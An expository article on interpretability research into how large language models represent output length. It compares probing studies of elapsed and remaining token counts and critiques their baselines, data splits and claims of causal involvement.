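# Hidden units that track output length in large language models: finding them and testing what they do

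## What counts as a length unit

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the network takes in the prompt and everything written so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A sampling rule then picks one token to add to the text, and the process repeats until the rule picks the end-of-sequence token (EOS), which prints nothing and ends the answer.

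Answers tend to stop at a sensible length, although nothing in this procedure visibly keeps count. This may often need little explanation. Once the question is answered and the last sentence is complete, EOS becomes the most likely next token for the same reasons that make any other token likely. It is harder to explain in this way how a model meets a request for an exact length. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for sentences of a given number of words ending in a given word. For targets below 11 words, almost every sentence had exactly the right length, and at 24 words the median error was still under four words. Some activation (a number the network computes along the way) must have carried information about length.

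The EOS token cannot carry information about length, since a model uses the same EOS after five tokens as after five hundred. The activations at a given step must therefore differ depending on whether the model is about to stop or continue. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, traced the high probability that translation networks give to empty translations partly to the use of one very frequent token to end every sentence, whatever its length.

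### Inside one step

The models in these studies are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream:

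```
  embedding of the current token
+ attention output, layer 1
+ feed-forward output, layer 1
+ attention output, layer 2
+ ...
= final residual stream  →  one score per vocabulary token
```

Every token position has its own such sum, but only the sum at the last position determines the next token. A position cannot use tokens that come after it, so the last position is also the only one with access to the whole text, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes of a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers.

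An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. At the current position, each head computes a vector called a query, takes its dot product with a vector called a key at each position so far, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It uses those weights to average another set of vectors, called values, then multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream. Only heads can move information from one token to another, such as the "ten" in a prompt that asks for ten words to the position where the model is writing. The attention output is the sum of what all the heads in a block add.

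The feed-forward block processes each position separately. In its standard form it computes $W_2 f(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, where $x$ is the input and $f$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The entries of the inner vector $f(W_1 x + b_1)$ are the neurons. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues.

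### Four quantities called length

Papers on this subject use "length" for at least four quantities. The elapsed count, $t$, is the number of answer tokens written so far. The output length, $T$, is the number of tokens in the whole answer, and the remaining count, $T - t$, is the number still to come. The target length is the length the prompt states or implies.

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its method with a four-token answer to the question "How old is the son?". Suppose the answer is "He is ten." and the prompt had added "Answer in three words." The answer has three words, but its token count $T$ is 5 because the paper counts EOS as part of the answer.

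| Token just written | Elapsed count $t$ | Output length $T$ | Remaining count $T - t$ | Target length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 words |
| is | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 words |
| ten | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 words |
| . | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 words |
| EOS | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 words |

The answer meets its target of 3 words exactly, but $T$ is 5 because it counts the tokens the network emits, including the full stop and EOS. Other tasks measure length in characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text and found that it represents a count of characters. That task depends on the count for the current line, however long the whole text is.

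Within a single answer $T$ is fixed, so $T - t$ falls by one each time $t$ rises by one. A unit whose activation rises by the same amount with every token tracks both equally well, and a graph of one answer doesn't show which of them it encodes. Comparing answers of different lengths separates the two. At $t = 3$, a 5-token answer has 2 tokens left and a 50-token answer has 47. A unit whose activation is proportional to $t$ takes the same value in both. It counts the tokens so far and carries no information about the end of the answer beyond what one could guess from the usual length of answers.

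How well $t$ predicts the remaining count, $T - t$, depends on the data. If all answers had the same length, $t$ would determine $T - t$ exactly. If every step had the same chance of ending the answer, the expected remaining count would be the same at every $t$, and a perfect clock would explain none of the variance in the remaining count. A probe may therefore predict the remaining count well partly because it reads a clock and the dataset contains answers of similar length.

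A unit that encoded $T$, by contrast, would hold one value from the first token to the last, so it could not signal when to stop unless something compared it with the elapsed count. Its value would also have to be a forecast, because under random sampling the same prompt yields answers of different lengths, and $T$ is not yet determined when the prompt ends. Merzouk and colleagues therefore describe what they predict from that point as the centre of a distribution of lengths.

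The target length, by contrast, depends only on the prompt. If the model writes fifteen words for a ten-word target, the target is still ten. Some prompts state the number. In others, the kind of text determines it. Dunefsky and colleagues found signs of a countdown near the end of SHA-256 hashes, a type of digital fingerprint that always has 64 hexadecimal digits, and near the end of tweets quoted in news articles, where the usual cap is 280 characters. Such a countdown runs to the end of the hash or tweet, so it matches $T - t$ only when the answer ends there too.

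The central studies examine different quantities. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) predicted the elapsed count, which they call the generation time step. Merzouk and colleagues predicted the total length $T$ from the end of the prompt and the remaining count $T - t$ at every position of the answer. Dunefsky and colleagues examined how the model compares a target length with the current position. A finding about the elapsed count is not evidence about the remaining count, which has to be tested separately.

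### What the unit could be

"Unit" is as loose a word as "length". Strictly, a neuron is one entry of the inner feed-forward vector. These entries are worth examining individually because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately, which makes the vector's axes special. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues point out that if it were rotated together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the individual coordinates would hold different numbers but the model would behave exactly as before.

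The best-known length units in Meta's Llama-2 models (2023) are single coordinates of the second layer's attention output, which has 5,120 coordinates in Llama-2-13B-Chat. They are not neurons in the strict sense. Moon and colleagues recorded activations at four places in each layer: the attention output, the residual stream after attention, the output of the feed-forward block, and the residual stream after both blocks. They did not record the inner feed-forward vector.

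Each of those coordinates is a sum over all the heads in the block, because the output matrix mixes the heads' outputs. The coordinates also use the axes of the residual stream, so the rotation argument applies to them. The architecture gives no reason to expect single coordinates to matter, but they might, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* allows that quirks of training can favour some axes over others.

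Some papers call coordinates of this sort "neurons". *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) uses the word for any single dimension of a vector that a language-processing network has learned. Moon and colleagues write "hidden units", which is the safer term.

An attention head is larger, often with 64 or 128 dimensions of its own, and it adds a whole vector to the stream, so a researcher who wants one number per head has to choose a summary. Dunefsky and colleagues used the norm, or overall size, of the part of the head's output that comes from a chosen earlier token. They called three heads "countdown heads" because their norms, taken together, grow as the sentence nears its target. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats both heads and single feed-forward neurons as the basic components on which to intervene, since each adds its own vector to the stream.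 A coordinate of the attention output is not a component in this sense, because it is one entry in the sum of many components' vectors.

The remaining candidate is a direction, a list of weights $w$ that turns a vector of activations $h$ into one number, $w \cdot h = \sum_i w_i h_i$. A single coordinate is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. Merzouk and colleagues use one direction that spans the residual stream at all layers together. One direction may not be enough, because Gurnee and colleagues found that character counts lie along curved shapes in several dimensions, and a straight line can capture only part of such a curve.

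### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small model trained to predict a quantity from a frozen language model's activations. The simplest probe is linear, $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$. A probe with a hidden layer can also detect nonlinear relationships, but then part of the calculation may happen in the probe rather than in the language model.

Two scores recur. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error, here in tokens. In the toy example the true remaining counts at the four tokens before EOS are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and Merzouk and colleagues imagine a probe that predicts 6, 3, 4 and 1. The errors are 2, 0, 2 and 0, so the MAE is 1. The other score, $R^2$, sets the squared errors against the spread of the true values $y$ around their average $\bar{y}$:

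$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0. The imagined probe scores 1 − 8/5 = −0.6, so it does worse on this measure than a constant guess of 2.5, even though both have an MAE of 1. Four tokens are too few to evaluate a real probe, and choosing 2.5 requires knowing the true values in advance. Still, an error in tokens is hard to interpret without the error of a constant guess for comparison.

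Interventions, unlike probes, change an activation while the model runs. Scaling multiplies a unit by a chosen factor during generation. A factor of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, and a negative factor flips its sign. Ablation removes the unit's information by setting it to zero or to its average. Dalvi and colleagues checked their neurons by ablating them and measuring the network's performance again. Steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha w / \lVert w \rVert$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The choice between scaling and steering matters a great deal for a unit near zero, because multiplying it by ten does almost nothing, whereas the steering vector is the same size at every token.

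Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. Dunefsky and colleagues took pairs of prompts that asked for the same final word but different sentence lengths. They copied activations from the run with the shorter target into the run with the longer one and checked whether the final word became likely at the earlier position. The model produces these copied activations in ordinary use, but multiplying a unit by minus ten may well give an activation that it would not produce. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers repeat the swap over many components to find the circuit behind a behaviour.

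### Three claims that need separate evidence

Calling part of a network a length unit may mean only that a probe can read the length from it. To show this, the probe only has to predict length well on new answers, compared with a sensible baseline, and the term "length-related unit" implies no more than that. The length the unit encodes may have no effect on where the answer ends. A transformer needs position information to handle word order, and a unit could track the number of tokens so far for that reason alone.

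Scaling and steering test a stronger claim, that changing the unit changes the length. Being able to read length from a unit does not imply that the unit controls length, or vice versa. Pushing the residual stream along any direction that raises the EOS score will shorten answers, even if the model's normal activity along that direction has nothing to do with length. Damaging the model can also change length, for example by making it repeat itself until it reaches the token limit. A change in length is therefore better evidence when the text stays good and an equal push in a random direction does not have the same effect.

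The strongest claim is that the model uses the unit to determine when to stop in ordinary runs. Merzouk and colleagues can read the remaining count from their direction and change length by steering along it, but they don't make this claim, which they think would require activation patching or ablating the direction's natural activity. Moon and colleagues likewise warn that a unit's $R^2$ does not guarantee its involvement. They then scaled their units, which tests whether the units can control length. Testing whether the model normally uses a unit requires removing the information it carries in an ordinary run and checking whether answers still end in the same place. Even a null result would be inconclusive, because other units may carry the same information.

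## Probing for the number of tokens already written

The elapsed count is the easiest of the four lengths to probe for, because investigators know its true value at every step, before the answer ends. Moon and colleagues looked for it in chat models from the Llama, Phi-3 (Microsoft) and Qwen-2.5 (Alibaba) families. They saved each model's activations as it shortened sentences, then trained a small network to predict from a single saved activation vector how many tokens the model had written.

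### From summaries to training data

The sentences come from a Google dataset that pairs news sentences with shorter versions. It is split into 200,000 pairs for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. In the test set, the short version averages 45% of the original's length. For example, one 22-word sentence reports that an Armenian midfielder may miss a match against Russia. Its reference summary has nine words, and the summary Llama-2-13B-Chat wrote has seven.

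Moon and colleagues used three prompts that differ in how much information about length they contain. The numbers in the last column illustrate the prompts using the midfielder sentence, with each word counted as one token.

| Prompt | Information about length | Numbers for 22 words cut to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| No-constraint | None; it asks for the sentence without its less important tokens | none |
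| Length | Tokens to delete | 13 |
| Priming | Tokens in the source, tokens to keep, tokens to delete | 22, 9, 13 |

The procedure then runs as follows.

1. The model writes a summary by greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest score, so each prompt yields exactly one summary.
2. When the model generates its $n$-th token, the researchers save the activation vector with the label $n$. They leave out the prompt's own tokens.
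3. They do this at each layer's four recording sites. If $x$ is the vector that enters the layer and LN is a normalization that rescales a vector to a standard size, the sites are

$$a = \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \quad r = x + a, \quad f = \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{LN}(r)), \quad o = r + f.$$

4. They divide the saved vectors at random into 90% for training and 10% for validation. The datasets hold between 13,366 and 30,938 examples, depending on the model and the prompt.
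5. For each site and layer they train a separate probe, $\hat{y} = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $h$ is the saved vector and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The probe has 100 hidden neurons. They report $R^2$ averaged over five training runs.

The probe has many weights relative to the amount of data it is trained on. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, whose vectors have 5,120 entries, $W_1$ alone has 512,000 weights. To limit overfitting, Moon and colleagues switched off a random tenth of the probe's units at each training step (dropout) and stopped training when ten passes through the data brought no improvement.

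Because the label is the elapsed count, training gives the probe no reason to find out how long the summary will be.

### Scores by layer and site

These are the $R^2$ scores for the No-constraint prompt, with the models' weights stored at 4 bits each. "After attention" is the residual stream $r$, and "after both blocks" is $o$.

| Model | Attention output, layer 1 | Attention output, layer 2 | Attention output, last layer | After attention, layer 1 | Feed-forward output, layer 1 | After both blocks, layer 1 |
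|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

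Moon and colleagues single out the second layer's attention output and go on to search it for individual units. How much it stands out depends on the model. In Qwen-2.5-3B it scores 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the first layer. In Llama-2-7B it scores only 0.01 higher than the first layer, and the residual stream at the end of the second layer scores nearly the same (0.94). In Llama-2-70B with the Priming prompt, the first layer scores slightly higher (0.98) than the second (0.97). The safer conclusion is that the elapsed count is easy to read from early attention outputs in all these models.

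In Llama-2-7B, the probe's scores decline through the middle layers, and the score for the attention output recovers somewhat in the last layer. Moon and colleagues suggest that the model may be using position information again there, but the probe's scores cannot confirm this.

Putting more information about length in the prompt does not reliably raise the scores. In Llama-2-7B's second attention layer, $R^2$ rises from 0.95 without a length constraint to 0.99 with either the Length or the Priming prompt. In Phi-3.5-mini, it stays at 0.96 with Length and falls to 0.73 with Priming. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the model writes different summaries under each prompt, so the probe's data change along with the activations.

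The same problem affects the comparison of precisions. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and Moon and colleagues repeated the probing at 8 bits and at full precision. They conclude that precision makes no significant difference, and for Phi-3-mini the second attention layer scores 0.97 each time. But Llama-2-13B with the No-constraint prompt scores 0.96 at 4 bits, 0.70 at 8 bits and 0.68 at full precision, a large exception that they do not discuss. With the other two prompts, the same model scores 0.99 at both higher precisions. Coarser weights seem unlikely to encode the count better. It is more likely that the versions wrote different summaries, since a few that were much too long could change $R^2$ a great deal.

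Moon and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the summarization data and report that the scores improved for every model, but they did not improve at every site. In Llama-2-13B without a constraint, the score rises from 0.96 to 0.99 at the second attention layer and falls from 0.93 to 0.88 at the last attention layer.

### The near-zero score in the first layer

The strangest result is the drop in $R^2$ in the residual stream after the first attention block. In Llama-2-7B, $R^2$ is 0.94 for the attention output $a$ but 0.00 once the embedding $x$ of the current token is added. It rises to 0.90 after the next feed-forward block.

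Moon and colleagues explain the drop by saying that the embeddings contain little length information and that this information accumulates through the layers. They are probably right about the embeddings. These models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which marks position by rotating the queries and keys inside each attention head. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) points out that this leaves the residual stream unmodified. The vector $x$ that enters the first layer is therefore the same for a given word at every position.

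The feed-forward block's output $f$ scores 0.84, even though the block's only input is $r$, which scores 0.00. Since $f$ is a fixed function of $r$, it cannot contain information about the elapsed count that $r$ lacks. The information must therefore already be in $r$, where the probe failed to extract it, so accumulation cannot explain the recovery.

A made-up example shows how a probe can miss a signal in this way. Suppose one coordinate of $a$ follows the elapsed count perfectly with a variance of 1, and the embedding adds word-to-word variation with a variance of 99. The best linear prediction from that coordinate then has an $R^2$ of 1/100. The signal is still recoverable in principle, because a word always has the same embedding, and a probe that identified the word from the other coordinates could subtract its contribution. The probe would have to learn this from some 20,000 examples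 before early stopping ended its training. Moon and colleagues list no rescaling of the activations among the probe's settings, whereas the model's feed-forward block receives a normalized vector, which may explain part of the difference.

The probe's failure to beat a constant guess at this site also suggests that it trained badly. The vector $r$ includes the current word's embedding, which alone should predict the elapsed count a little, since a full stop usually comes near the end of a one-sentence summary.

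$R^2$ here measures how easily one kind of probe extracts the count, not how much information the site holds about it. The second attention output of Llama-2-7B scores 0.95 and the residual stream it feeds into scores 0.90, possibly because the count is easier to extract before other material is added to it. The scores therefore do not establish that attention outputs hold more length information than the residual stream.

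### How precise the reading is

The size of the error in tokens at a given $R^2$ depends on the spread of the counts. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 20, their variance would be about 33, and an $R^2$ of 0.95 would leave a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 1.3 tokens. At 0.99 the error would be about 0.6 tokens. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 500, an $R^2$ of 0.95 would leave an error of about 32 tokens.

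The summaries in this dataset are short. In the examples that Moon and colleagues print, the unmodified model writes seven or nine words. If the saved vectors came from the 1,000 test sentences, which the paper does not specify, the dataset sizes imply that summaries averaged 13 to 31 tokens. The results therefore show that a probe can distinguish the third token of a summary from the twelfth, but they do not show whether it could distinguish the 300th token of an essay from the 320th.

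The random split is a separate concern because Moon and colleagues do not say whether they kept whole summaries together. If they shuffled individual vectors, about 18 of the vectors from a 20-token summary would go into the training data and two into the validation data. The probe could then have been trained on the sixth and eighth tokens of the midfielder summary and tested on the seventh. Vectors from one summary share a topic and a prompt, so a probe with half a million weights might identify the summary and interpolate between the positions in its training data.

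It is not known how much this inflated the scores. Leakage would be worse for a probe of the total length $T$, because every vector from a summary has the same $T$, so recognizing the summary would be enough to give the answer. A probe of the elapsed count still has to place the vector within the summary. Moon and colleagues also appear to have used the same 10% to decide when to stop training and to compute the reported score, since they describe no third portion. Holding out whole summaries, and ideally a different kind of text, would remove most of the doubt. The high scores are still believable, because the architecture makes position easy to recover.

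### How attention can reveal a count

An attention head's weights always add up to one, so the average weight per token falls as the number of tokens the head can attend to grows. This makes a token count available with almost no extra computation.

As an illustration, take a prompt of 30 tokens and an answer of which the model has written 10. A head that attends evenly to everything gives each token a weight of 1/40. Suppose also that one entry of the value vectors is 1 for answer tokens and 0 for prompt tokens. The head's output in that entry is then the answer's share of the attention, 10/40 = 0.25, and the prompt's share is 0.75. The ratio of the two, multiplied by the prompt's length, returns the count: (0.25/0.75) × 30 = 10. In general, with a prompt of $p$ tokens, $t$ answer tokens and an answer share of $w$,

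$$w = \frac{t}{p+t}, \qquad t = \frac{p\,w}{1-w}.$$

The share alone doesn't determine the number of answer tokens when prompts vary in length, since 60 prompt tokens and 20 answer tokens also give 0.25. This problem doesn't arise if a head attends equally to only the answer tokens and one marker at the end of the prompt. After $t$ answer tokens, the marker's weight is then $1/(t+1)$ whatever the prompt's length, or 1/11 after 10 tokens.

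Both schemes lose precision as the text grows. With the 30-token prompt, going from 10 to 11 answer tokens raises the share from 0.250 to 0.268, while going from 100 to 101 raises it by less than 0.002. Short summaries fall in the range where counting by attention works best. The relation between $w$ and $t$ is also curved, so a probe with a hidden layer can fit it better than a linear probe.

The example may also explain why the second layer often does better than the first. In the first layer, a value vector depends only on the token itself. A summary made by deleting words consists almost entirely of words that also occur in the prompt, so a first-layer head can't easily use value vectors to tell the answer from the prompt. It can use distance instead, because with RoPE, how strongly a head attends to the prompt's fixed closing words can depend on how far back they are. By the second layer,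 each position's vector can already encode whether it comes before or after those words. This explanation is a conjecture that $R^2$ scores cannot confirm.

There is good evidence that models extract position from attention. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained language models from scratch with no position signal. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 13.10, against 13.05 for a model with a learned vector for every position. They then trained a two-layer probe to predict each token's position, from 0 to 1,023. The probe did no better than chance on the first layer but could predict position within four layers. By the middle of the network, it was about as accurate as a probe of the model with learned position vectors. Its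 predictions became less precise further into the text, as expected if the network counts using shares of attention.

Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the signal comes from causal attention, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The tenth token can therefore attend to ten tokens, and the eleventh to eleven. To test this, they trained a model without causal attention, which fills in masked words using the text on both sides. Its perplexity was 147.18 without positional encodings and about 4 with them.

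Theoretical work also supports the conjecture. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a single layer, attention plus feed-forward, can compute absolute position and write it to the residual stream. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and the networks Haviv and colleagues trained needed more than one layer. Position can affect activations even before training. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) cites a result that the variance of the activations in a freshly initialized network falls with position. Averages generally behave this way, since the average of 40 unrelated numbers varies less than the average of 10.

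*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes another source for the position signal besides counting: similarity between the embeddings of nearby tokens. In models with RoPE, several sources may combine. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* separates two of them by removing the causal mask from a trained model. Every position then attends to the same number of tokens, so any remaining sign of absolute position must come from the residual stream.

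All this makes a high $R^2$ on the elapsed count unsurprising, even in a model that ends its answers purely by their content.

### When training to stop makes a network count

Training a network to predict EOS may also lead it to keep a count of tokens. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, tested this on networks that are tiny by present standards. They trained pairs of networks on the same data, one with EOS at the end of every example and one without, and compared their performance on longer sequences.

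Most of the networks were LSTMs, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a single hidden state. In one task, they had to close brackets in the right order in strings with two types of bracket. For nesting up to four deep, the training strings had 88 to 116 symbols and the test strings had about 1,000. The networks trained without EOS scored 0.86 on choosing the correct closing bracket, and those trained with it scored 0.60. With nesting up to six deep, the scores were 0.98 and 0.68.

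Newman and colleagues then plotted the hidden states along the two directions in which the states varied most. The states clustered by which brackets were still open. In the networks trained with EOS, each cluster was stretched out, and the state moved from one end to the other as the string went on. They call these shapes "length manifolds". On strings longer than any in training, the states bunched up at the ends of the clusters or left them. The bracket task itself does not require keeping track of length, and they hypothesize that the networks did so to predict EOS.

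Their other experiments qualify the result. In SCAN, a task that turns commands such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions, they trained on outputs of up to 22 actions and tested on longer ones, forcing every network to write the correct number of actions. LSTMs trained without EOS got 61% of the sequences right, against 18% for those trained with it. In the LSTMs trained with EOS, the hidden states stayed in one cluster, a "length attractor", once EOS had become the most likely token. At the same cutoff, small two-layer transformers got 58% right without EOS and 53% with it, and at a cutoff of 25 those trained with EOS did slightly better. Leaving out EOS did not consistently help in German-to-English translation.

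Networks trained without EOS also tracked position to some extent. SCAN requires this, since a network has to keep track of how many times it has already turned left. In the bracket task, every training string ended with all its brackets closed, so closing brackets became more common near the end, which was a subtler cue to position. When Newman and colleagues cut a random number of symbols off the ends of the training strings, the networks without EOS closed the brackets perfectly at ten times the training length.

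A clock was useful in the bracket experiment because the training strings were so similar in length that, after 80 symbols, the end was always between 8 and 36 symbols away. A chat model's answers vary far more in length.

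## Probing for the number of tokens still to come

After a model has written 12 tokens of an answer, attention can recover the elapsed count from those tokens. The remaining count, $T - t$, depends on text that the model has not yet written. A probe can at best forecast it, because under random sampling two runs can share the same first 12 tokens and end 100 tokens apart. An investigator can label token 12 with its true remaining count only after the model emits EOS, and cannot do so at all if the answer runs into the token limit.

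### Two probes and two references

Merzouk and colleagues' Completion Length Probe predicts $T$ from the prompt's last token, and their Remaining Count Probe predicts $T - t$ at each answer token. Each reads the states from all layers as one vector, which has about 135,000 entries for Llama-3.1-8B. Because both probes are linear, there is little risk that they calculate the length themselves instead of reading it from the model's states, a concern Hewitt and Liang raised in 2019.

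Two simpler predictors serve as baselines. The constant median predicts the median remaining count in the evaluation data at every position, and no other constant has a lower mean absolute error there. The exact countdown starts from the Completion Length Probe's forecast and subtracts one for every token written, stopping at zero. It tracks the number of tokens written without error but uses no activations from the answer.

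Beating only the constant median proves little, because a probe may be able to do that from the number of tokens generated so far and the usual length of answers. Beating the countdown, which subtracts the tokens generated so far from the length forecast at the end of the prompt, is better evidence that activations during the answer add information to that forecast.

The table repeats the invented probe predictions for "How old is the son?" from the first section and adds both references. The constant of 8 follows from the error Merzouk and colleagues report.

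| Tokens left | Constant median | Exact countdown | Remaining Count Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Mean absolute error | 5.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The countdown starts five tokens too high and falls at the right rate, so it stays five tokens too high throughout. The Remaining Count Probe has the smallest error, even though its estimate rises from 3 to 4, which a true remaining count never does.

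### What the end of the prompt predicts

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B, all tuned to follow instructions, on seven datasets. Merzouk and colleagues ran the most controls on Llama with GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where its answers average about 230 tokens. These are the errors in predicting $T$ before the answer begins:

| Predictor | Mean absolute error in tokens |
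|---|---|
| Constant median | 58.7 |
| Length of the prompt | 52.4 |
| Words in the prompt | 52.0 |
| Length and words together | 50.5 |
| Completion Length Probe | 42.3 |

The three middle rows come from ridge regression, a linear fit that penalizes large weights, and use no activations. Ridge regression on prompt length and vocabulary alone gives half of the probe's improvement over the constant median (8.2 of 16.4 tokens). Long word problems tend to need long solutions, so a predictor can estimate output length partly from the prompt, without access to the model.

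Most of the probe's 42.3-token error is sampling noise, because answers to the same problem vary in length. Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each test problem and compared the length of each with the median of the other nine. The average difference was 34.8 tokens. It fell to 30.0 when they used the median of all ten, which includes the answer being compared and so understates the difference. They put the true spread between these figures, and no predictor that reads only the prompt can have a lower average error than that spread. If the limit is 34.8, the probe achieves 69% of the possible improvement over always predicting the same median length, and the surface features achieve 34%.

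The Completion Length Probe beat a baseline that always predicts the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset tested. On the five natural-language datasets, its error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the baseline's.

The probe's most impressive scores are on two synthetic datasets, but these scores deserve the least weight. In Count, the model is prompted to count from 0 to $n$, and in Countdown from $n$ to 0, with $n$ no higher than 300. On Countdown, the probe's error for Llama was 5.3 tokens, compared with 150.2 for always predicting the median. But the training and evaluation sets each contain 301 prompts, one for every $n$ from 0 to 300, so they appear to be the same prompts. The state at the end of a prompt does not depend on sampling, so the probe would have been trained on the same inputs used to evaluate it.

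All three models had much lower errors on Countdown than on Count (29.7 tokens for Llama). This is probably because a Countdown answer begins with $n$, so the last prompt state must encode $n$ just to predict the next token, whereas every Count answer begins with 0.

### What the answer adds

During the answer, the Remaining Count Probe had an error of 36.6 tokens for Llama on GSM8K, compared with 70.2 for the constant median and 44.0 for the countdown. The probe's error was lower than the constant median's in all 20 combinations. Compared with the countdown's error, it was more than a token lower in 13 combinations, including all six for Mistral, within a token in two, and more than a token higher in five.

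| Dataset | Llama: median | Llama: countdown | Llama: probe | Olmo: median | Olmo: countdown | Olmo: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 | 124.3 | 94.5 | 76.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 | 178.8 | 131.9 | 123.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice with reasoning) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 | 184.8 | 127.2 | 133.5 |
| OpenThoughts-1k (long reasoning) | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 | 219.0 | 191.8 | 196.0 |
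| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 | 151.0 | 140.9 | 116.8 |

The activations may still contain the relevant information even though the linear probe predicts less accurately than the countdown. The countdown is given the exact elapsed count, while the probe has to extract both the elapsed count and a forecast of $T$ with a single weighted sum. Giving the probe the countdown's prediction as an extra input would test more fairly whether activations during the answer add information.

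The probe's seven-token gain over the countdown is also ambiguous, because the text of an unfinished answer can show that it is nearly over, as when a maths solution reaches "The answer is 12". A predictor that reads this text without the model's activations might match some or all of the gain. Merzouk and colleagues tried surface features only at the end of the prompt.

They tested whether the probe would do well with meaningless labels, following Hewitt and Liang's idea of control tasks. In one version, they shuffled the remaining-token counts within each answer, so the labels 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 might become 1, 4, 0, 3, 2. A probe trained on such labels can learn the answer's average, here 2, but not how the count falls from token to token. In the other version, they shuffled labels across a whole training batch. Scored against the true counts, these probes had errors of 67.6 and 66.5 tokens,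 compared with 34.5 for the properly trained probe from the same run.

Merzouk and colleagues conclude that the probe's advantage comes from tracking position within the answer rather than from the answer's overall length. The within-answer shuffle preserves information about overall length, yet it improves on the constant median by less than three tokens. Most of the remaining improvement could come from the elapsed count alone, so the constant median is easy to beat and the comparison with the countdown is more informative.

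A probe on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave similar results on GSM8K. Its error during the answer was 32.8 tokens, compared with 85.8 for always predicting the median. Merzouk and colleagues trained that probe only once, and they do not claim that the signal grows with model size, since the models come from different families.

### Moving the probe to another dataset

A probe may learn little more than how long the answers in its training data usually are. To check, Merzouk and colleagues trained the Remaining Count Probe on one dataset, tested it on another, and compared it with a baseline that always predicts the new dataset's median. Probes trained on natural-language datasets beat this baseline in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on Count or Countdown beat it in 2 of 28, both when trained on Count and tested on Countdown. For Llama, a probe trained on OpenThoughts-1k had an error of 133.1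 tokens on MMLU-Pro, compared with 172.5 for the baseline and 228.9 for a probe trained on Count.

Their explanation is that a single feature of the prompt fixes the length of a synthetic answer, so the probe can use any direction that correlates with this feature, even one unrelated to length elsewhere. In Countdown, the probe may be reading the current number instead of length, since a model that has just written "40" has 40 numbers left to write. In Count, the current number rises as the remaining count falls, so a probe that relied on it would predict longer remaining lengths as the answer neared its end. The Llama probe trained on Countdown did fail badly on Count, with an error of 183.8 tokens against 117.8 for the constant.

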